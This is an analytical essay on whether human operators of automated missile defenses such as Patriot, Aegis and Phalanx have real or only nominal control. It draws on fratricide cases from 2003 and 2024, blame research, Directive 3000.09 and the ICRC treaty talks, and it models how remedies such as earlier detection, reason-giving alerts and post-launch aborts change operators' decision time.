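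Treating rockets and aircraft differently is a problem because the crew often relies on the machine to tell them which one they face. Patriot shot down two aircraft in 2003, both because the system had reported a missile. A rule that exempted missiles from human review would have exempted those two shots. The distinction is safest for threats that fly in ways no friendly aircraft does. A mortar bomb flies a steep, short arc that no airplane follows, and nothing friendly approaches a ship at 850 meters per second just above the waves. Cruise missiles, drones and radar-homing missiles overlap with aircraft in speed and height, so the system's label for them needs checking. Even a very distinctive flight path can belong to a target that doesn't exist, like the phantom ballistic missile of 2003.

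### Who takes the blame

It seems unfair to hold an operator responsible for an outcome they could not have changed. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that this happens regularly. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, Elish writes, the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

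Elish's cases come from outside the military. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were keeping the reactor cool, and reporters initially blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of a critical water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its airspeed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the pilots, who then stalled the aircraft. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. A failed handover then counts as the pilot's failure, even if the handover's design made it likely. A missile defense that formally gives its operator a few seconds to veto a shot could shift blame to the operator in the same way.

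The missile cases fit this pattern to varying degrees. It fits the reprimand that an Army board recommended for the tactical director in 2003, who had at most 14 seconds to abort a shot that nobody had meant to fire, but not the Tornado case, in which neither inquiry faulted the crew. After an Iranian Tor battery shot down a Ukrainian airliner over Tehran in January 2020, an Iranian general said that any mistake was "made by one of our members." According to Bode and Watts, the crew had about 10 seconds to interpret the radar data, could not reach its superiors, and had heard repeatedly that cruise missiles were coming. But a person probably chose the target, because an airliner flies too differently from a cruise missile for the software to have confused them. The operator could also have seen that the aircraft's speed and height were those of an airliner.

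Elish does not claim that every automated system has a crumple zone. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the blame fell on its manufacturer. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and months of inquiries had already traced the fault by the time the press reported the accidents.

Blame alone is poor evidence that a role was nominal, because people are also blamed for decisions they really controlled. Elish's argument adds a motive: an organization may keep an operator who lacks the time or information to do the job so that someone can be blamed for failures.

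### Deciding before the raid

Schraagen, another psychologist, agrees in *Bounded Autonomy* that blaming the operator misses the real causes. He compares it to blaming a nurse for a medication error caused by how the hospital is organized. But he draws a more reassuring conclusion, that if other people make the important decisions earlier, human control is also exercised earlier and by those people. Schraagen separates "platform autonomy," a weapon's ability to select and engage targets by itself, from "mission autonomy," the tasks and limits that people set beforehand. For example, the operators of a close-in gun set the minimum and maximum speeds of the targets it may engage.

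Missile crews and their commanders choose the mode, the area to defend, the types of target and when to switch the system on. Davidovic cites Aegis, which lets a ship's captain combine "doctrines" so that the ship can act alone against one kind of threat but needs a person's approval for another. The captain may have had days to set the doctrine for supersonic missiles before facing one that leaves two seconds for a decision.

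In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes formalizing such decisions in an "advance control directive," modeled on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. Commanders would authorize a weapon's fast actions before deployment, after studying them in simulations slow enough for people to follow. A commander would be morally responsible for the result only if they were free to refuse, knew how the system behaves and were capable of making the decision. Devitt presents this as a framework and leaves others to work out the legal requirements and operational limits.

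The four conditions apply to these planners as well. They have authority and plenty of time, and their choices change what the weapon does. They know a lot about the kinds of tracks to expect, but nothing about the particular track that will later appear. Schraagen quotes a related objection from the philosopher Linda Eggert, that human control before activation does not show that human control is unnecessary afterward.

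Schraagen replies that a weapon that surprises its commander after activation was not tested properly, and that close-in weapons carry little risk because they target objects, not people. Neither answer covers the Tornado, because the jet met the criteria that Patriot's designers had given its software, and it had two people inside. Schraagen himself notes that close-in weapons will destroy friendly targets that match their settings. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* uses the Tornado to argue that shifting decisions to machines may reduce human error but also introduces new kinds of mistakes.

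Tighter criteria would help up to a point, but a real missile that flew slightly outside them would get through. Designers therefore define a broad range of speeds, heights and angles. Some friendly aircraft will always fall inside that range, so planners rely on other safeguards to protect them.

Those safeguards can fail without anyone changing a setting. Suppose that 1 in 100 returning jets flies like a missile, that 1 in 50 fails to answer the identification challenge, and that the two are unrelated. Then 1 jet in 5,000 does both. With 200 flights a day, the system would wrongly classify a jet about once every 25 days. If the identification equipment on the ship or battery breaks down, no jet's answer gets through, and the rate rises to 2 a day. A plan that was reasonable with working equipment is then disastrous. The crew of the Gettysburg was in something like this situation without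 knowing it.

People who exercise control at the design stage also lack the information they most need if operators can't influence the design, because operators are often the first to find out where the designers' assumptions were wrong. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that military accidents are more likely when developers hear from operators only in the final tests, when it is too late to change the basic design. Hawley describes Patriot's development in much the same terms.

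Control exercised before an engagement is therefore real, but it is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. It may be the best control available against supersonic missiles over open sea, but somebody still has to notice when an assumption has failed if friendly jets are returning to a defended airfield.

### Stopping the next shot

An operator who is too slow to stop the first shot can still have a real role in stopping later ones. Suppose identification has failed, ten friendly jets return one minute apart, and the system treats each one as a missile. An operator who needs two and a half minutes to understand the problem and order a halt will lose three jets and save seven. A fully automated system with the same faulty data would fire at all ten.

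To stop the Gettysburg's second shot, someone with the authority to call it off had to learn that the first target was friendly, and believe it, within about a minute. A crew that believes it has just destroyed a missile, as the Patriot crew may have in the second shootdown of 2003, will if anything trust the next label more.

### How to tell a real role from a nominal one

Official descriptions of the operator's role are often too vague to show whether it is nominal. In 2014 Lord Astor, speaking for the Ministry of Defence, told the British Parliament that a person had to authorize weapons release even with Phalanx. But Phalanx fires by itself in automatic mode, so his statement can cover that mode only if switching the gun on counts as authorization. Watts asked the British government to release more about what operators do, and suggested modeling this on the overview of C-RAM that the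 United States gave to a United Nations expert group.

Veto rates would be some evidence of whether the operator's role is nominal, but they are easy to misread. If 10 of 1,000 engagements are wrong, one operator might stop 5 of the wrong ones and 10 correct ones, while another vetoes 15 at random and stops an average of 0.15 wrong ones. Both have a veto rate of 1.5 percent. A rate of zero is also ambiguous, because the machine may have made no errors or the crew may always agree with it.

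Exercise staff could separate these cases by inserting friendly aircraft falsely labeled as threats among correctly labeled threats, then counting how often the crew stops an engagement of each kind. The crew's judgment improves the outcome only if it stops a larger share of the wrong shots than of the right ones. If it stops half of each, its vetoes are unrelated to whether the machine is wrong.

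A crew that misses all 10 planted errors could still have a true catch rate of up to 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Missing 30 out of 30 would put the rate below 10 percent at the same level. The errors should be rare and unannounced, because crews that expect them will look harder than usual. One planted error per crew per week would probably be rare enough, and would give an army with ten crews 30 results in three weeks.

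Varying the deadline would help show why a crew misses errors. If the crew catches few errors in 10 seconds but most of them in 60, it needs more time. If it catches few at either deadline, as the Tornado case might suggest, more seconds won't help, and the cause is more likely to be missing information or too much trust in the label. Staff could then repeat the test with a working link to headquarters. They should also record whether each veto came before the launch, since even a correct veto has no effect if it comes too late.

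Authority is harder to test in an exercise because much of it depends on what happens to officers after they decide. If an officer who wrongly holds fire loses a command, while one who wrongly fires under the rules is cleared, crews will learn to fire when in doubt, even if the manual allows them to hold. Disciplinary records would show this better than a simulator. Hawley saw the errors of 2003 recur in Patriot software tests. Those tests may already have produced some of the other figures, but no counts from them appear to be public.

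## Can design, training or rules restore an effective human decision?

Some remedies give the operator more seconds before the deadline, and others reduce the number of seconds the operator needs. A few make wrong engagements rarer, so less depends on the operator.

To compare them, consider an operator who has 15 seconds to find and judge a doubtful track but typically needs 20. In the lognormal model, that operator meets the deadline in 28 percent of attempts. Each row below changes one thing by an assumed amount, chosen to be plausible for the defenses and experiments already described.

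| Change | Available time | Typical time needed | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 s | 20 s | 28% |
| Practice makes the operator faster | 15 s | 15 s | 50% |
| The operator can abort during a 9-second interceptor flight | 24 s | 20 s | 64% |
| A distant sensor detects the threat 10 seconds earlier | 25 s | 20 s | 67% |
| An alert explains what is doubtful about the track | 15 s | 7 s | 94% |

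### Detecting the threat earlier

Detecting a threat farther away gives the defense extra time equal to the added distance divided by the threat's speed. Another 10 kilometers adds about 7 seconds against a ballistic missile at 1.5 kilometers per second, 12 seconds against a sea-skimming missile at 850 meters per second, and 40 seconds against a jet at 250 meters per second. Radar aircraft add more time than any other remedy. One that extends a ship's view to 100 kilometers can lengthen the time for a decision from 2 seconds to 90.

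But the crew then depends on a network that can fail. The cruiser Gettysburg had help of this kind on the night it fired at two returning jets. TWZ reports that the ship had repeatedly lost its Link 16 connection in the preceding days and hours. Its identification equipment also sometimes failed to match replies to the tracks from Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network that combines radar data from several ships and aircraft. The cruiser and the carrier were also giving aircrews conflicting information.

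Old data can mislead a crew as badly as missing data. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, an essay by the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites research in which people were significantly worse at identifying targets when position updates arrived about ten seconds late. A jet flying at 250 meters per second travels 2.5 kilometers in ten seconds. A display that shows the age of each track, and which sensors and links are working, would let a crew give less weight to old or incomplete data. Without that information, longer detection range gives the crew more time to decide, but the picture it relies on may still be wrong.

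### Different rules for different targets

Preset rules can reduce the number of tracks a person has to judge, though they don't extend the deadline. Suppose 20 tracks appear at once, each with a 30-second deadline, and 18 of them are flying in ways that no friendly aircraft could. An operator judging all 20 gets 1.5 seconds for each, which is too little time to decide. If the system engages the 18 automatically and waits for approval on the other two, the operator gets 15 seconds for each. An alert operator who typically needs 7 seconds would then judge a given track in time in about 94 percent of attempts.

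Patriot and Aegis crews already divide threats this way. One weakness is that the choice of rule depends on the software's label, and in 2003 a phantom ballistic missile triggered the automatic rule. It would be safer to sort tracks by what the radar measures directly, such as a speed and angle of descent that no airplane can match, and to require a second radar to confirm the track before the system fires by itself. A phantom caused by interference at one radar would usually fail that check, unless the same interference reached both. Confirmation takes time, so it suits a Patriot battery with 30 seconds better than a launcher that has 7 seconds to defend a border town.

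Someone also has to choose what the system does by default with doubtful tracks. If it holds fire until the operator approves, every late approval of a real threat is a miss. At a 94 percent success rate, the system would miss about one in 16 real threats this way. Commanders might accept this for two tracks out of 20 when the alternative is shooting at friendly jets, but probably not for all 20.

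### Alerts that give a reason

A bare warning leaves the operator to work out what is wrong. In the naval monitoring experiment, a list that named each change worked far better than a simple marker. A missile console could do the same for doubtful tracks, for example by showing that a track is on a return route for friendly aircraft, or that the identification equipment has received no replies at all for 40 minutes.

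The operator would then start with a specific doubt instead of a screen full of symbols. The alert operator who needs 7 seconds is in roughly the same situation, which is why this remedy does so well in the table. The remedy also shortens the time needed to notice the problem, a time that is not included in the table.

The software can report a reason for doubt only if it has the data to detect it. It can compare a track with the return routes if someone has loaded them, but it can't flag a flight that nobody entered in the plan. It can also detect that friendly codes are missing; the battery that shot down the Tornado lacked one set.

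False alarms matter as well. Suppose 10 of 1,000 engagements are wrong, and the alert flags 8 of those 10 along with 5 percent of the correct ones. The crew then has about 58 flagged engagements to examine, of which one in seven is wrong, compared with one in a hundred without the alert. This makes a veto much easier to justify. If the operator stops half of the wrong shots among the flagged engagements, and the two kinds of error are equally harmful, vetoes do more good than harm as long as the operator stops fewer than about 8 percent of the correct ones. Without the alert, the limit is 0.5 percent. However, the two unflagged wrong shots will probably go ahead, because a crew that relies on the alert has little reason to examine the other engagements.

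No published study seems to have tested such alerts on missile crews. In a simulated ship-defense task, the list of changes made people miss more when they had several other things to do, which gives some reason for caution.

### Aborting after launch

If the crew can abort an interceptor after launch, they can fire on time and keep checking while it flies. This adds at most the interceptor's flight time, which is about 9 seconds in the sea-skimming example, 14 for a PAC-3 at full range, and around 42 for an older Standard Missile meeting its target 50 kilometers away. An operator who typically needs 20 seconds to finish checking has a 79 percent chance of finishing within 30 seconds before launch, and a 94 percent chance with another 14 seconds after launch.

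Unlike almost every other way of giving people more time, this one doesn't delay the shot. It therefore suits threats that would kill many people if the crew hesitated. It helps least with weapons that have the shortest deadlines, because their interceptors or shells are in the air for only a second or two.

An abort still wastes an interceptor, which mattered in 2026, when U.S. interceptor stocks had fallen by well over half. If the target turns out to be a real missile, the crew may not have time for another shot. The crew also has to keep doubting a track it has just treated as hostile. Designers could make that easier by keeping the reasons for doubt on the screen until impact, with the abort control next to them.

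### What the Army changed in its training

After the 2003 shootdowns, the Defense Science Board told the Army to train Patriot crews on confusing scenarios as well as routine drills. The Army was slow to build that kind of training. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017) found that most air defenders' training still stressed technical knowledge of their system over decision-making. Experts had usually developed their decision-making skills over a whole career.

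According to Graves and colleagues, Hawley thought in 2011 that crews lacked the necessary understanding of how the system worked, where its data could be wrong and what the data meant in context. He believed that prioritizing automated technology over soldiers' performance had contributed significantly to the problems in 2003, and that the Army's training practices and standards would not produce the expertise such a system requires. He later reported that the same kinds of error kept appearing in software tests, which suggests that crews still lacked that expertise in 2017.

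The trainer was meant to narrow that gap. The researchers interviewed Patriot experts, collected events that force a decision, and used them to build desktop exercises about a fictional air defense mission in the southeastern United States, using only unclassified information. The exercises were meant to show new tactical control officers and assistants how an expert reasons about an ill-defined problem, rather than which switch to press.

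Tactical control assistants and warrant officers from an air defense brigade at Fort Bragg tried the trainer and rated their own understanding and skills before and after. Their ratings rose in all 11 areas, but the rise was statistically significant in only six. Graves and colleagues concluded that the trainer would effectively supplement existing instruction.

These ratings are encouraging but weak evidence. Soldiers who have just finished a course they enjoyed may feel more capable without being so, and in the driving research, people who felt they had seen enough did not reconstruct the traffic significantly better. An exercise with planted errors, run before and after the training, could show what the ratings can't: whether a crew would catch a misclassified jet, and how many seconds the training would save.

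The researchers also concluded that a trainer doesn't have to reproduce a classified system to teach people how to think about it, which makes the training cheap and easy to distribute. But one failure before 2003 was that operators had never heard about the tracks Patriot's software was known to mislabel. If those details are classified, an unclassified trainer can teach crews to be skeptical in general but not which labels to distrust.

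An army with limited training hours might do better to teach crews what a wrong label looks like than to drill them for speed. In the earlier example, a Patriot operator with 30 seconds had about a 50 percent chance of a correct takeover. Cutting the typical time from 20 to 15 seconds would raise that chance to 58 percent, while increasing the share of errors noticed from 70 to 90 percent would raise it to 64 percent.

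Training can also make crews too suspicious. Suppose a course helps operators stop 7 of 10 wrong shots instead of 5, but raises their mistaken vetoes from 0.5 to 1 percent of 990 correct shots. They would prevent two more wrong shots but let about five more threats through. Instructors therefore need to score both kinds of error and include real threats that look odd.

### The Navy after the Gettysburg

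The Navy combined training with software repairs. Officers told TWZ that the Navy's combat training organization had begun 15 initiatives since the shootdown, in addition to the $55 million spent on Aegis software. The repairs were not yet finished.

The number of initiatives and the money spent on them measure effort, and the Navy has not published how many errors its crews now catch. The effect of repairing the identification equipment is easier to estimate. In the earlier illustration, the system misclassified about one returning jet every 25 days with working equipment and two a day without it, so the repair cuts errors by a factor of 50. A crew with broken equipment would have to catch 98 percent of the false labels to do as well, and no evidence on human performance shows a rate close to that.

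Equipment will break again, though, and on the Gettysburg the people on watch did not know it had broken. It would help if whoever found a fault told the watch, and the crew then stopped treating a missing reply as a sign that a track is hostile. This simple procedure would take no time in the final seconds because the crew would have done it hours earlier. It is unclear from TWZ's account whether any of the 15 initiatives covers it.

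### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The main American rule on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires weapons to be designed so that the people who command and operate them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". It also requires evidence that a weapon performs well under realistic conditions. The directive doesn't set a minimum time for human judgment or define what level is appropriate. It also doesn't prohibit any particular weapon, as the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told reporters when the revised version came out (Breaking Defense, 2023).

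The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts operator-supervised systems that protect crewed bases, ships and vehicles from time-critical or saturation attacks, provided they don't select people as targets. The exemption is understandable, since missile defenses of this kind have existed for decades and can't wait for a person to act. But it means that the weapons whose operators have the least time can skip the review most likely to check whether those operators can do their job.

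The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one designed so that operators can intervene and stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. If the target is an airliner, even the first wrong shot is unacceptable. An operator who has 7 seconds but typically needs 20 would stop that shot in about 2 percent of attempts, so on a strict reading the weapon would not count as operator-supervised against anything that might be an airliner. The Pentagon could settle such cases by measuring how often crews stop planted errors, which would fit the existing requirement for realistic testing.

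Another clause requires interfaces to give operators clear feedback on the system's status. The watch team aboard the Gettysburg did not know that the ship's identification equipment had failed, so the clause evidently has little effect unless someone checks compliance at sea.

The rule may be changing. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) says the memorandum orders a sweeping revision of the previous administration's guardrails on military AI. The memorandum also told the Pentagon to preserve the chain of command and operational authority, according to *Trump's AI mandate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece. The deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear whether the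 Pentagon met it.

A narrower revision could still help if the Pentagon required tests and a minimum catch rate for each mode separately, instead of for the weapon as a whole. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* warns that people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised." This confusion is a practical danger for Patriot because a battery moves from one category to the other when its crew changes the mode. In 2003, a director who had the wrong mode in mind gave the order that brought down an F/A-18.

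### Pressure to take people out

Commanders also have reasons to reduce human involvement. In August 2025, Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, who headed the Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, said future defenses should be accurate and trustworthy enough to destroy drones and missiles without involving a human. "We will push the boundaries on that, because we have to," he said, as quoted in Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says*.

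Gainey's argument depends more on the number of drones than on their speed. A propeller-driven drone can leave a gun crew more than a minute, which is enough time for one alert operator to judge about seven drones. If 100 arrived together, judging them all would take about 14 operators who never duplicated each other's work, and no display or training course makes one operator 14 times faster. Gainey expected swarms to grow large enough to overwhelm current defenses.

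But he made this conditional on the system first identifying the threat correctly. He also thought adding sensors, intelligence and people mattered more than autonomy. Those additions would help a human supervisor too, so he is less opposed to human control than the headline suggests. The hard case is a swarm arriving while friendly drones and helicopters are in the same airspace, because the system must then identify each aircraft correctly.

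The war with Iran added to the pressure. Aviation Week's *U.S. Army Needs New Strategy, Improved Command For Air Defenses* calls it part of the largest air and missile defense fight in the country's history. In October 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a directive to speed up work on counter-drone weapons. A spokesperson for the task force in charge said it would not accept slow bureaucracy against a fast-moving threat (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Hegseth also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for organizing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Faster purchasing could shorten the testing that would show whether operators can make decisions in time, even though it does not by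 itself shorten the time they have.

*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in Washington on September 16, 2026, said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The hearing dealt with military targeting in general, where planners often have time that a missile crew doesn't. Still, the warning fits the shootdowns in which a person approved a wrong shot. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that senators have begun to write their own rules.

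### The Red Cross and the Geneva talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has called for a treaty on autonomous weapons since 2021. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets without human intervention after a person activates it. Close-in guns such as Phalanx fit this definition when they fire by themselves, and so do vehicle defenses such as Trophy.

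The ICRC proposes a treaty that would restrict autonomous missile defenses rather than ban them all. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects a user can't predict, including many that rely on machine learning. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, and only where no civilians are present. The treaty would also limit how long they operate, the area they cover and the number of engagements they make. A person would have to be able to supervise them, intervene in time and switch them off "to the maximum extent feasible."

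Against a supersonic missile, the maximum feasible intervention during the engagement may be none, so the clause gives the crew no more time. The ICRC also argues that the legal duty to take precautions may in some circumstances require a commander to choose a weapon that allows rapid intervention over one that doesn't. That could affect what armies buy, because an interceptor that the crew can abort would have a legal advantage over one that it can't.

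The cap on engagements could also prevent errors. If a system had to stop after one automatic shot at a possible aircraft until the crew had checked the result, faulty identification would lead it to shoot down one returning jet instead of ten. The same cap would be disastrous during a missile raid, so the limit would have to differ by target type and would again depend on how the system classifies its tracks.

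Keeping autonomous weapons away from civilians works for a ship at sea but is hard to apply to a defense that protects a city. A Patriot battery in automatic mode beside a town fires over the people it is defending, and airliners may be nearby. If the treaty applied the limit literally, it could forbid automatic mode where a missile that got through would kill the most people. Negotiators would probably need an exception for defenses against incoming missiles, which would raise the question of how the exception applies when a system mistakes a jet for a missile.

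Much of the record would also fall outside such a treaty. The ICRC's paper excludes computer tools that only advise a person, and people decided to fire in the Vincennes and Gettysburg cases and probably in the Tornado case. The laws of war also mainly protect civilians and people who are no longer fighting, not a country's jets from its own missiles. Of the aircraft these crews shot down, only the Iranian airliner was civilian.

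A treaty is not close. The ICRC and the UN secretary-general had asked governments to finish negotiating one by 2026. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN agreement with 128 member states that covers mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that states at the convention's November 2026 review conference could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate binding rules.

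*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that early in the week of the conference, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, every operative part of the text was in dispute. Early on Saturday, November 21, Russia still refused the word "negotiate" and reportedly also objected to "prohibitions and restrictions." The conference settled on a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument," leaving its content and legal force open. Because decisions need consensus, any member can block a binding version later. Løvold, who supports a treaty, blames both the United States and Russia for weakening the text.

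The ICRC (2026) said it regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate. Four days later its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (ICRC, 2026).

The lack of a treaty makes little immediate difference to missile crews, because the ICRC's proposals would have left most of these defenses in service with much the same supervision. A treaty might have mattered more indirectly, by requiring governments to show that their operators can intervene in time. Some supporters of stricter rules think weapons should run more slowly. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that designers may need to build autonomous systems to work at human speed, and that decisions made earlier can't replace control during use. A missile defense can slow down to human speed only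 when the threat leaves time to spare.

### A five-second minimum

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes requiring a delay of at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement. Directive 3000.09 sets no minimum delay. Under the proposal, commanders could waive the delay when operations required it, and defenses against incoming munitions would be exempt.

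The group derives the number from driving experiments, which it interprets as showing that people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness, and that comprehension improves up to about seven seconds and more slowly after that. It takes its upper limit of ten seconds from the research on late position updates.

People need about seven seconds to count the cars in a traffic scene, but they placed the cars more accurately with up to 12 seconds, and their judgments of relative speed were still improving at 20. A missile operator can read speed from the display, so that part of the job probably takes less than 20 seconds, but the experiments don't show that five seconds is enough for a sound judgment. In the lognormal model, even the alert operator would finish within 5 seconds in only 25 percent of attempts, and the slower one almost never would.

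The upper limit on the delay has a different problem, which is that the research on late updates doesn't support it. A position that reaches the display ten seconds late is out of date, but an operator who thinks for ten seconds while the radar keeps updating has ten more seconds of fresh data. The research is a reason to fix the network.

The exemption causes more trouble than the number. The essay uses the Tornado as its example of a person who was in charge in name only, and puts the time at less than ten seconds, whereas the British board estimated about a minute. But Patriot's software had labeled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, in other words an incoming munition. The exemption might have covered the very case that the essay cites. Most of the other mistaken shootdowns are similar:

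| Case | What the crew or system thought it was | Would the exemption apply? | Time before firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Anti-radiation missile | Probably | About 60 s |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Ballistic missile | Probably | Practically none after the launchers were ready |
| Vincennes, 1988 | F-14 fighter | No | About 220 s |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Anti-ship cruise missiles | Probably | About 60 s at most for the second jet |

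The Vincennes is the only case where the rule would clearly have applied, and its captain already had 44 times the minimum. The rule might have helped most with the F/A-18 in 2003, where the launcher fired as soon as it was ready. To see the mistake, the director only had to realize that the order had started a launch, which didn't require identifying a track. A five-second countdown on the screen could have made that obvious, and five seconds may be enough to cancel an unintended launch. But the system was reacting to a supposed ballistic missile, so the exemption would probably have removed the countdown too.

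The group reasonably defends five seconds as a minimum, because no remedy can work if the operator has no time at all. It doesn't claim that the delay would have saved the Tornado, and it allows that services and commanders could require longer. A five-second rule is also easier to check than one requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment," because an inspector can look for the gap in a system's logs. But developers may treat the minimum as sufficient, and operators may learn to wait five seconds and then approve.

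The exemption would work better if it depended on the time left instead of the label. The group exempts Trophy and C-RAM on the grounds that physics sets their deadlines. A system could calculate the last moment it can launch an interceptor and still reach the track, and wait five seconds whenever that moment is more than five seconds away. A ship with 2 seconds left to fire at a supersonic missile would fire at once, while the crew that shot down the Tornado would have had to wait, however the software classified the aircraft. Waiting would sometimes remove the chance of a second shot. But the calculation would use the radar's measurements of position and speed, so misidentifying the track could not by itself cancel the delay.
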